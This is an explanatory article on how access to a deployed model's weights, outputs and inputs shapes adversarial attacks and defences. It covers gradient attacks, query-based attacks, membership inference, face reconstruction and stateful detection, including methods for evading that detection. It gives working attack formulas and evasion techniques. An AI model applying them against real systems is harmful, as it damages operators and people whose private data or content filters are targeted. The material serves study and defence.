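# Open and closed machine-learning systems: how access to a deployed model changes the ways it can be attacked and defended

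## What makes a deployed machine-learning system open or closed?

A deployed machine-learning system is a trained model in regular use, together with the software and hardware around it. Examples include the filter that screens photographs on a social network and the camera unit that reads speed limits for a car. The system is open if outsiders can obtain its model, meaning at least the learned numbers and the layout of the calculation, and run it themselves. It is closed if the model stays with its operator, so that outsiders see only its outputs or its behaviour in the world. An attacker who has the model can test ideas on it in private, as often as they like, instead of having to work only from what they can observe.

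### Models, weights and adversarial examples

A machine-learning model is a program that turns an input into an output using rules learned from examples rather than written by hand. Developers choose its architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and training sets the thousands to billions of numbers in it, called weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs the model on many examples, measures the error with a formula called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The architecture and final weights together determine what the model does, so anyone who has both can run an exact copy.

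A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. An image classifier receives a picture as a grid of pixel values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each of three colours. It calculates a score for every category and outputs the highest-scoring one as the label. In many newer systems, a vision encoder first turns the image into a list of numbers that summarises its content. A later part, such as a small classifier or a language model, then works from that list. Good encoders are expensive to train, so developers often build on a published one.

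Operators who keep their model private commonly offer it through an API (application programming interface), a service that answers queries over a network. The customer's software sends an image or text to the operator's server, which runs the model and returns the result, while the weights stay on the server.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers usually limit the alteration with a perturbation budget, written ε. A common rule is that no pixel value may change by more than ε. This means |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i, where xᵢ is a pixel value in the original image and x′ᵢ is the same pixel value in the altered image. A budget of 8/255 allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

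Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, object that few real attackers work under such a cap. Someone who wants to get a compromising picture past an automated filter can crop it or add a border, provided viewers can still recognise the person. Gilmer and colleagues therefore count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, even if it did not start as an ordinary image. Their objection is fair, and it limits what a laboratory result can prove, because a model that withstands every change of 8/255 may still fail on a large and obvious one. Researchers still use the small budget as a standard mainly because it is easy to measure and compare.

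### A set of separate exposures

In ordinary use, an "open" model is an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes its code and training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also treats a release as open if it includes only the weights, and adds that most such releases leave out the datasets and training software. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, has a stricter standard that requires the weights, the architecture, the code that runs the model and "sufficiently detailed data information". *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) adds a higher grade for systems released with their complete training data and training code. Mozilla, which advocates open models, counted 16 notable open releases up to September 2026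 and found none with the data information that the Initiative requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Closed systems also vary in how much access they give. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven ways of sharing a model, four of which are usually considered closed. In the most restrictive of these four, the developer keeps the model entirely private. In the least restrictive, customers can fine-tune the model through an API, which means they can train it further on their own data and so influence its weights without seeing them.

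Gradings like these are useful in debates about licences and policy, but a security analysis has to cover the whole attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can observe, influence or copy the system. Several of those points do not depend on what the developer publishes.

One factor is how much detail the output gives. An image classifier's API may return a score for every category or only the winning label. Scores help an attacker much more because they show whether a small change to the image has brought the model closer to an error, while the label stays the same until the error happens. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) formally rank one piece of information above another if an attacker can quickly compute the second from the first. Scores rank above labels because the largest score identifies the label. They also take into account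 how many queries the attacker has left.

Systems also differ in how much control an attacker has over the input. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes digital from physical attacks. In a digital attack, the attacker chooses the exact values that go into the model, for example by uploading a prepared image file to a web service. In a physical attack, the model receives its input through a camera, so the attacker can only arrange the scene, and the resulting pixels vary with the angle, distance and light. This makes physical attacks harder, but they are still possible. Examples listed by the US standards institute NIST (2025) include printed eyeglass frames that misled face-recognition systems and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs.

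Openness also depends on who owns the hardware. An on-device model runs on a machine that belongs to the user, such as a phone or a car, and the user may be the attacker. Four systems, each in its typical form, differ on these counts as follows.

| Exposure | Downloadable model | Cloud image-moderation API | Face recognition in a phone app | Traffic-sign reader in a car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | On the phone, within reach of a skilled owner | In the car's computer, usually harder to reach |
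| Architecture | Yes | No, though attackers can guess | As for the weights | As for the weights |
| Training data | Rarely | No | No | No, though road signs are public |
| Code | For running the model, rarely for training it | No | Compiled, inside the app | Compiled, inside the car |
| Output | Everything, including intermediate values | A label, often with scores | Match or no match | A symbol on the dashboard, or the car's behaviour |
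| Customising | Holders can retrain it themselves | A service from some operators | Enrolling a face | None |
| Hardware | The holder's | The operator's | The user's | The owner's |
| Input | Exact pixels | Exact pixels of an uploaded file | The scene before the camera | The scene before the camera |

A system can be open in one way and closed in another. The moderation API hides its weights but accepts any file an attacker prepares. The phone app stores its weights on the attacker's device, but in normal use it takes its input from a live camera. Neither is more open overall, and a defence that suits one may be useless for the other.

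### What the attacker knows

Security researchers describe access to a model as white-box, grey-box or black-box, meaning full, partial or no inside knowledge of it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, defines these terms more exactly by writing the attacker's knowledge as a list of four things, θ = (D, X, f, w). D is the training data. X is the set of features, the form in which the model receives its input, which for most image models is just the pixels. The letter f stands for the learning algorithm, including the kind of model and the loss it minimises, and w for the trained weights and settings. A hat over a letter marks the attacker's own approximation of that item.

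- With white-box access the attacker knows all four, (D, X, f, w).
- With grey-box access the attacker typically knows the features and the kind of model, collects similar data and trains a set of weights on it, which gives (D̂, X, f, ŵ). If the kind of model is also unknown, the attacker picks a plausible one, and f becomes f̂.
- With black-box access all four are approximations, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

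The model an attacker trains this way is called a surrogate model because it stands in for the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the attack on a surrogate and then uses it on the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends many versions of an input to the target itself and uses its outputs to improve them.

Sources differ on whether white-box access must include the training data. Under the strict definition it must, so a downloadable model without its training data gives only grey-box access, which is how NIST classifies it. Kurakin and colleagues require only the architecture and the weights. Their definition is more practical here because an attacker needs only those two to run the model and calculate how each pixel affects the result.

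On that reading, the downloadable model is a white box. The moderation API is a black box that anyone can query, but it becomes a grey box if the attacker learns which published vision encoder its operator built it on. The phone app is a black box to a stranger who holds a face up to the phone, but a white box to an owner who manages to copy the model file out of it. The same is true of the car, except that each test from outside requires putting a sign in front of a real vehicle. Access therefore depends on the attacker and the time, and a product can be a black box to most people and a white box to a few.

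"Black-box" is the least precise of the three terms. Kurakin and colleagues distinguish black-box attackers who can query the model from those who cannot. Among those who can, some see scores and others see labels, and Gilmer and colleagues add that the operator may limit the number of queries. Attackers also vary as much in their background knowledge, though they always have some. Biggio and Roli point out that anyone who attacks an animal classifier knows that its developers trained it on pictures of animals. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that information about the training data or training process can compensate for not knowing the model, making attacks almost as potent as those made with knowledge of it. One "black-box" attacker may thus have a similar dataset and send thousands of images to a service that returns precise scores, while another gets a single chance to fool a passing car.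 A claim that a system resists black-box attacks means little unless it specifies the queries allowed, the form of the output and the data available to the attacker.

Knowing about a system's defences is separate from knowing about its model. An attacker may know the weights but not that there is a filter in front of the model, or may know only about the filter. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. Researchers test closed systems against white-box and adaptive attackers, even when they know of no such attackers, to estimate the worst case.

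### What the attacker wants

NIST sorts attacks by the property of the system that they violate. Five goals cover most of the ground.

- Causing errors. The attacker wants a wrong output, such as a banned picture that passes the filter or a stranger's face that unlocks an account. Most authors speak of a targeted attack if only one particular wrong label will do and of an untargeted attack if any will. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that have the intended effect.
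- Copying the model. Model extraction means copying a model, exactly or in behaviour, from its answers to queries. NIST files it under breaches of privacy, since the weights are the operator's secret.
- Recovering training data. An attacker may try to find out whether a certain person's photograph was in the training set, or to reconstruct the photograph itself.
- Misusing the model's abilities. This concerns mainly models that generate text or images. The attacker wants a capable model to do something that its developer has tried to prevent.
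- Planting faults. Someone who can tamper with the training data, the code or the weights can leave a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small sticker in the picture.

NIST also has a class for attacks on availability, including inputs that require so much computation that other users have to wait.

How open a system is determines which of these goals are worth pursuing. Nobody needs to extract a model that is free to download. But when people download models from sources they cannot check, an attacker can reach strangers by planting faults in a model. This harms the users of the open model, whereas extraction harms the operator of a closed one.

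### Open-weight and closed models in late 2026

Some developers have switched between open and closed releases. OpenAI published GPT-2, kept GPT-3 closed and returned to open weights with gpt-oss. Meta published its Llama models and then kept Muse Spark closed. The analyst firm RedMonk found in September 2026 that nearly all of the largest and strongest open-weight models came from China, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

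Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the strongest American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. This comparison excludes models that laboratories have not released, so the gap to the most capable closed models may be larger.

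The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI, the research group behind *Open-weight models*, estimated an average lag of four months in May 2026 and a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October. The lag was about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that used photographs of half-built furniture, the closest of these measures to image recognition. Two years earlier, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of one year for models in general, as TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking* reported. It is uncertain whether the gap will keep closing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes how export controls on chips and new barriers to distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, could widen it to nine months.

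Someone who downloads a model may not be able to run it. The weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware noted that the setup Mozilla lists for running it calls for 64 or more specialised chips. These requirements exclude most hobbyists and some attackers. Dedicated image classifiers are far smaller, often small enough for a phone, so their size does not keep attackers out.

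A developer can also open a closed model at any time, but nobody can recall weights that others have copied. Tse and colleagues stress that the developer then can no longer see what people do with them. The operator of a closed model can still see how people use it. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that customers had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned their accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributes the discovery partly to Anthropic running the models itself.

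## What can an attacker do with a model's weights?

Someone who has a model's weights and architecture can calculate exactly how each pixel of an image affects the model's error. This lets an attacker produce adversarial examples with little computation, and a single calculation is enough against many undefended classifiers. The weights can also help an attacker find out which data the developer trained the model on, but their advantage over query access alone is smaller for this purpose and depends on what else the attacker knows.

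### The gradient and the one-step attack

Developers train models with backpropagation, which works backwards through the model's calculation to find how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. An attacker can run the same procedure with the weights held fixed to find how much the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL(w, x, y), where w stands for the weights, x for the image and y for its correct label.

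The gradient is a list with one number, gᵢ, for each pixel value. If gᵢ is positive, raising that value increases the model's error, and if gᵢ is negative, lowering it does. The size of gᵢ measures how strong the effect is. An attacker who has the weights can compute the whole list by running the model once forwards and once backwards, however large the image. Without the weights, an attacker can only estimate these numbers from the model's outputs, which usually takes many queries.

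Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned the gradient into a one-step attack. For a small change δ to the image, the new loss is approximately

L(w, x + δ, y) ≈ L(w, x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ.

The attacker wants the sum to be as large as possible. Since the perturbation budget ε applies to each pixel value separately, the attacker gains nothing by using less than the full allowance on any of them. The best choice is +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever it is negative, which gives

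x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(w, x, y)).

To get a specific wrong label, the attacker replaces y with that label and subtracts the step, which lowers the loss for that label.

The underlying idea was applied to spam filters before neural networks. Biggio and Roli trace it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few wording changes could get a message past a linear filter and leave it readable.

### A linear example

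Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels with a linear score, s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, where the pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a positive score means the first label. A colour image of 3 × 224 × 224 has 150,528 values. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts ε from each value with a positive weight and adds ε to each value with a negative one. The score then falls by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight and n the number of values. With m = 0.001 and ε = 8/255, the fall is

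(8/255) × 0.001 × 150,528 ≈ 4.7,

though no pixel value has changed by more than 8 of its 255 steps.

Many classifiers convert such a score, s, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 2 means 88% confidence in the first label, and the score of −2.7 after the attack means 6%.

Random noise of the same strength barely changes the score. If every weight has a size of exactly 0.001 and each pixel value moves up or down by 8 steps at random, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.012. The attack shifts it 388 times as far because all 150,528 small effects move the score in the same direction. The attacker needs the weights only to work out whether to raise or lower each pixel value.

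The change in score also depends on the number of pixels. With the same average weight, the score for a 28 × 28 grey image would change by only 0.025. But training may well produce smaller weights for larger images, so image size alone does not determine how vulnerable a model is.

For a linear model, no other change within the budget does more damage than the one-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget of a quarter of the brightness range, it raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

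### Where deep networks differ

In a deep network, the effect of a pixel depends on the values of the other pixels, so the gradient changes as the image changes. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are still close enough to linear for the same explanation to hold, because developers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this on networks whose output consists of many linear pieces joined together. If the explanation were right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece, but the path between them crossed many pieces, more than a path in a random direction did. The linear example therefore explains how small changes can add up, but it does not accurately describe a deep network.

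An attacker can allow for this by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, used steps of a single brightness level, and about ten of them for a budget of 8. The general method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

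xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(w, xᵗ, y))),

where xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The symbol Π stands for projection, which brings any pixel value that has left the budget back to the nearest permitted one. If a value starts at 120 and the budget is 8, it can move freely between 112 and 128, and a step to 129 puts it back at 128. PGD often begins at a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can repeat it from several starting points and keep the most damaging result.

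A search of this kind could get stuck at a poor solution. To test how often this happens, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at distinct altered images with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence comes from small images and is not a proof, and they acknowledged that rare, more damaging points could exist. Many researchers now use AutoAttack, which *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as a combination of four attacks that needs no tuning, so that a badly chosen step size does not make a model look safer than it is.

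### Measured error rates

Early tests of the one-step attack produced very high error rates in undefended models trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories.

| Undefended model | Images | Budget ε | Error rate under attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
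| Neural network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Neural network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1, on rescaled pixel values | 87.15% | Goodfellow and colleagues |
| Neural network | MNIST | 0.3 | 93.6% | Mądry and colleagues |

Without an attack, the last of these networks misclassified only 0.8% of the digits. The MNIST budgets are large: 0.25 is about 64 of 255 brightness steps, a change anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended their choice by arguing that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or background, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

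Attacks on photographs require much smaller changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio attacked Inception v3, which sorts images into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection, using all 50,000 of the collection's validation images. With a budget of 2 brightness steps, the one-step attack halved the share of images that the model labelled correctly. They also tried a repeated attack that aimed for the label the model considered least likely, such as "airplane" for a picture of a dog. It made the model wrong on most images even at fairly small budgets.

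More recent models can be just as fragile. CLIP is a published model that matches images with text, and many other systems use its vision encoder. *FPT-Noise* (2025) tests a defence for CLIP against ten steps of PGD with a budget of 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can record. The defence raised accuracy under attack by an average of 52 percentage points over the original model, so the attack must have lowered undefended CLIP's accuracy by at least that much. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), an attack with full access to a face-recognition model succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests and more than 80% in all of them.

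Not all undefended models fail this badly. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) applied white-box PGD to detectors of AI-generated images. Against a detector built on the published vision encoder DINOv2, the attack's success rate never exceeded 62%, which the paper attributes to how DINOv2 learns to represent objects and parts of images. Another attack might do better, since PGD can miss adversarial examples that exist.

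Training a model on adversarial examples also greatly limits what an attacker can do with its weights. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four ImageNet models trained this way, which label 71% to 80% of ordinary images correctly and still label 42% to 62% correctly under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. An attacker with the weights of such a model can roughly double its error rate, but cannot make it fail on nearly every image.

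### Practising in private

Besides computing gradients, an attacker who has the weights can practise on a private copy of the model. A failed attempt uses a little computing time and does not alert the operator.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, estimated the cost of reconstructing a person's face through a commercial face-recognition service. At $0.001 or more per query, an attack that needs 100,000 queries costs at least $100, which would not stop a determined attacker. Detection is probably the greater obstacle, because the attack sends long series of similar faces, and the operator can notice this and cut off access. The cost advantage of having the weights is also shrinking, since Li and colleagues developed a method that works without them and needs about 3,500 queries per person, or $3.50 at the same price. One attack that uses the weights runs the model about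 120,000 times to reconstruct a first face and 20,000 times for each further one, but nobody charges for those runs or monitors them.

An attacker can also test attacks on the exact model that the target uses. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model to resist attacks, and it labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Seven steps of PGD calculated with the model's own weights reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack calculated on a separately trained copy, with the same architecture and training method, reduced it only to 64.2%. When the copy had ordinary training instead, accuracy fell only to 86.0%. Knowing the design therefore helped in attacking this model, but less than having the exact weights.

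An input that works on an attacker's own copy of the model may still fail against the deployed product if the product resizes or filters images before the model receives them.

People who have the weights can also change them, for example by retraining a language model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests.

### Was this record in the training set?

A membership inference attack tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Balancing Transparency and Risk* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that trains a model on its cancer patients' records. Anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that the person was a patient there and had cancer.

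Membership inference attacks work because models usually have a lower loss on examples they were trained on than on new ones. An attacker can often calculate the loss from the scores that a closed service returns, so the weights may not add anything. Hintersdorf and colleagues expect the weights to help because they also reveal the intermediate values of the calculation. But *White-box vs Black-box* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2019) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best possible attack depends only on the loss, so black-box access is as good as white-box access. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) makes a similar argument and calls black-box attacks nearly as effective as white-box ones.

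Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024) dispute the proof's assumptions in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* In the proof, the probability of ending up with a given set of weights depends only on the training loss. But standard training moves the weights in steps of finite size, and they show that the best attack then also depends on the gradient for the record and on the curvature of the loss (how quickly the gradient changes). An attacker needs the weights to calculate either one.

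They used this result to build a white-box attack and compared it with LiRA, a leading black-box attack. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the white-box attack identified 7.52% of the members in a set of shopping records, and LiRA identified 0.98%. The white-box attack had little or no advantage on images. It identified 0.89% of members on pictures of clothing, compared with 0.63% for LiRA, and 0.51% on handwritten digits, compared with 0.63% for LiRA.

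Even the result for shopping records depends on the white-box attacker already knowing every other record in the training set. Suri and colleagues therefore gave a black-box attack the same knowledge. On a smaller set of shopping records, the black-box attack ranked a random member above a random non-member 74% of the time, compared with 79% for the white-box attack. The weights do seem to help, but few real attackers know all the other records, and the white-box attack is much weaker without that knowledge. Suri and colleagues recommend the white-box attack for privacy audits by people who have the training data.

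Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2025), in *ImpMIA*, provide a fuller comparison for image classifiers. Their white-box attack uses a theoretical result about networks after long training: the weights are approximately a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples,

w ≈ Σᵢ λᵢhᵢ.

Here hᵢ is the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the margin by which the model scores the correct label of example i above the runner-up. The attacker calculates hᵢ for every candidate image and solves for the coefficients λᵢ. A large coefficient suggests that the image was in the training set.

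Golbari and colleagues tested attackers with side knowledge and attackers with none. The side knowledge consisted of the training settings, the share of members among the candidates, and candidates from the same source as the training data. The table gives the percentage of members found at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%. CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10 are collections of small photographs similar to CIFAR-10.

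| Images | No side knowledge: white-box | No side knowledge: best black-box | Side knowledge: white-box | Side knowledge: best black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.76 | 0.55 | 1.48 | 5.28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.86 | 7.90 | 9.66 | 25.98 |
| CINIC-10 | 5.32 | 2.27 | 3.67 | 7.59 |

On all three collections, the white-box attack won when the attacker lacked side knowledge and lost when the attacker had it. Someone with the weights can run either kind of attack, so having them is never a disadvantage, but publishing the full training recipe may give away as much as publishing the weights. The white-box attack also needs a pool of candidates that covers much of the training set. When the pool contained only a tenth of it, Golbari and colleagues found practically no difference between the white-box attack (3.01%) and LiRA (2.98%) at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

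Even these small percentages can matter to the people concerned. In the CIFAR-10 test without side knowledge, the training set had 25,000 images and the pool had 55,000 others. An attack that finds 2.76% of members correctly identifies about 690 images, with about five false alarms. The best black-box attack would have found about 140.

More detailed access may help an attacker more with some language models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that write by filling in hidden words over several rounds. An attack that used the whole curve of losses over these rounds found 15% to 40% of the training-set members at a false-alarm rate of 1%, while a grey-box attack that used less of this information found 3% to 10%.

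### Reconstructing the data

Membership inference starts with a record the attacker already has, whereas in a reconstruction attack they try to recover one they have never seen. The usual method for faces, called model inversion, combines the target model with a generator, a second model that produces realistic faces from a list of numbers. The attacker adjusts the numbers until the target model identifies the face as a certain person with high confidence. An attacker who has the weights can use the gradient to decide how to adjust the numbers. Otherwise, they have to search by trial and error, and *PPO-MI* (2025) notes that such attacks often need more queries and succeed less often.

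The reconstructed image may closely resemble a person without matching any particular training photograph. In *Do Vision-Language Models Leak What They Learn?* (2025), researchers reconstructed faces from MiniGPTv2, a published model that answers questions about pictures, without using its training data. The paper shows some of these faces beside training images of the same people, and the resemblance is strong. These examples show that a published model can leak recognisable faces, but not how often this happens.

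Another attack needs only the weights and has no direct black-box equivalent. In 2022, Haim and colleagues used the same weighted-sum equation as the membership attack above, but treated the images as unknown too and searched for a set that would reproduce the weights. They recovered dozens of training images almost pixel for pixel. According to Golbari and colleagues, attacks of this type have worked only on simple models with at most a few thousand training examples.

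In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) found a more basic limit. They proved that, for simple networks, many different sets of images can satisfy the equation equally well. For example, one can often replace a training image with two others, shifted in opposite directions, and still obtain the same weights. Under some conditions there are infinitely many such sets, and some are arbitrarily far from the real data. An attacker who relies on the equation alone cannot tell which set is real. The researchers also found that longer training, which makes the equation more accurate, makes reconstruction harder. But their proof leaves out any prior knowledge of the data, and real attackers usually have some, if only that the images are faces or that pixel values lie between 0 and 255. In their experiments, reconstructions became less accurate as this knowledge weakened.

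Publishing a model's weights also gives attackers unlimited time to work on them. Hintersdorf and colleagues point out that the weights still contain information about private data even after the data's owner has deleted it from the web. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, attackers can try methods that researchers discover years later.

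## What can an attacker learn by querying a closed system?

An attacker who can only query a closed system and read its answers can still find adversarial examples, usually with a few hundred to a few tens of thousands of queries. The attacker uses the answers in place of the gradient, which someone with the weights could calculate directly. But the operator receives every query, and the queries are so similar that software can often detect an attack in progress. Such defences stopped all or nearly all standard attacks in early tests. In 2023, researchers showed how to evade them, and newer designs are meant to restore the lost protection.

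### Estimating the gradient from scores

A score-based attack uses the scores that a service returns with its answer. If the service gives a probability for the correct label, the attacker can work out the loss from it, typically as minus its logarithm, and see how the loss changes when the image changes. The simplest method, called finite differences, tests one pixel value at a time:

gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h.

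Here L is the loss for the correct label, h is a small step, and eᵢ is a list with a 1 at position i and 0s everywhere else. For each pixel value, the attacker sends one copy of the image with that value slightly raised and another with it slightly lowered. An image with 150,528 values therefore takes 301,056 queries for one gradient, and ten steps of PGD would take about three million.

Testing one value at a time also changes the score very little. In the linear classifier described earlier, changing one pixel value by 8 brightness steps moves the score by about 0.00003, which the attacker can't see if the service rounds its answers. Randomly changing all the values at once moves the score hundreds of times as far, and the result gives a little information about every value.

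An attack called NES, after the "natural evolution strategies" it uses, exploits this. It adds n random noise patterns u₁ to uₙ to the image, each at strength σ, and combines the results:

∇L ≈ (1/σn) Σₖ L(x + σuₖ)·uₖ.

The sum gives more weight to patterns that raised the loss, and the parts of them that had no effect tend to cancel out. The resulting gradient estimate is rough, but the attacker only needs a direction that is better than chance. The attacker then uses the estimate in PGD in place of the true gradient.

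The Square attack uses random search instead of a gradient, and it works surprisingly well. It changes all the pixels in a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the loss goes up, and uses smaller squares as it proceeds.

### Attacks that see only the label

A decision-based attack uses only the model's top label. Small changes rarely alter the label of an ordinary image, so the Boundary attack starts with an image that the model already labels differently from the original. In a targeted attack, this can be any photograph of the target category. The attack then alternates between a small step towards the original and a random sideways step, discarding any step that brings back the original's label. It follows the decision boundary, the border between images with different labels, until it is close enough to the original.

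HopSkipJump speeds this up. It finds a point on the border with a binary search between the two images, then sends noisy copies of that point and uses their labels to estimate which way the border faces. NES also has a label-only version, which sends about 50 noisy copies of a point and uses the share that receive a given label as that label's score. This takes many queries. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports an average of 325,200 queries per CIFAR-10 image for label-only NES and 14,720 for the Boundary attack, under the same perturbation budget.

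Newer attacks need far fewer queries. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran six attacks on undefended models and recorded the average number of queries.

| Attack | Output used | Wrong label sought | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | A chosen one | 707 | 14,324 | 6,737 |
| Square | Scores | Any | 390 | 346 | 632 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | A chosen one | 1,246 | 13,237 | 7,956 |
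| QEBA | Label | A chosen one | 2,620 | 15,425 | 3,948 |
| Boundary | Label | Any | 605 | 6,468 | 730 |
| SurFree | Label | Any | 167 | 645 | 191 |

Every success rate in these tests was at least 99%, except that QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump, succeeded on only 53% of the ImageNet pictures. A complete NES attack on an ImageNet picture took less than a twentieth of the queries needed to estimate a single gradient by finite differences. NES limits the change to each pixel value, while the other five attacks limit the overall size of the change, so NES can be compared with them only roughly.

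### Hiding scores, limiting queries and charging for them

An operator can make some attacks much harder by returning only labels. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, ran the score-based and label-only versions of NES. On CIFAR-10, the median attack took 1,961 queries with scores and 6,447 with labels. On ImageNet, it took 10,213 queries with scores, while fewer than half of the label-only attacks finished within 100,000 queries.

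Attackers can choose a better label-only method, though. Square and SurFree are the fairest comparison in the table, because both accept any wrong label and both cap the overall change. SurFree needed less than twice as many queries as Square on ImageNet, and fewer than Square on the other two collections. Hiding scores therefore does little to hinder a well-informed attacker, at least if any error will do. It also hinders honest customers, who may want the scores to decide for themselves how strict a filter should be.

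Rate limits are even less effective against the efficient attacks. In 2019, Google's image-recognition service allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute, according to Chen and colleagues. At that rate, one finite-difference gradient takes almost three hours, an average NES attack on ImageNet takes eight minutes, and an average Square attack takes 12 seconds. To make the Square attack take a week, the operator would have to cut the limit to about 50 queries a day, which few paying customers would accept.

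Charging per query works in the same way. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual price at $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 queries. At the higher price, the average NES attack costs about $21 and the average Square attack 52 cents, so price is as weak a barrier to a single attack as it is to reconstructing a face. A spammer with 10,000 images would pay about $215,000 using NES or $5,200 using Square, so prices can deter mass attacks, but only if the cheaper methods fail.

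### Keeping a record of past queries

Rate limits and prices apply equally to all customers, while stateful detection tries to identify attackers by looking for the many near-copies of one image that a query attack has to send. On ImageNet, Li, Shan and colleagues found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than pairs of ordinary images.

A stateful defence stores past queries, or summaries of them, and measures how similar each new query is to them. If the similarity passes a threshold, the system responds, for instance by rejecting the query or closing the account. An important design choice is whether each account gets its own store or all customers share one.

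Chen and colleagues' system stores each account's queries separately. A neural network, the similarity encoder, turns every image into a list of 256 numbers. It is trained to give similar lists to an image and to rotated, shifted or brightened versions of it. For each new query, the system finds the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would be flagged.

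The attacks still succeeded, but the Boundary attack set off 288 alarms and label-only NES set off 6,377. An attacker would need a new account after each alarm. Both attacks set off one alarm for every 51 queries, the fastest rate possible for a system that waits for 50 neighbours.

Chen and colleagues then attacked their own defence with a method they called query blinding. The attacker disguises each query, for example by changing its brightness, hoping that the model's answer stays the same but the encoder no longer recognises the image. The best disguises came from a neural network trained to produce them. With these, the attack succeeded on 76% of images and set off 97 alarms per success. A simpler detector that compared raw pixels would have raised only 12 per success.

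An attacker with a single account would have to avoid setting off any alarms by waiting for old queries to leave the store. If the store kept queries for 100 hours, the best attack would take more than a year. If it kept the last 10,000 queries, the attacker could push out old ones by submitting random images. The total cost would be about $1,500 per adversarial example, compared with about $20 for an undefended model.

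These figures depend on the operator keeping the encoder private as well as the model's weights, because an attacker who had the encoder could design disguises offline.

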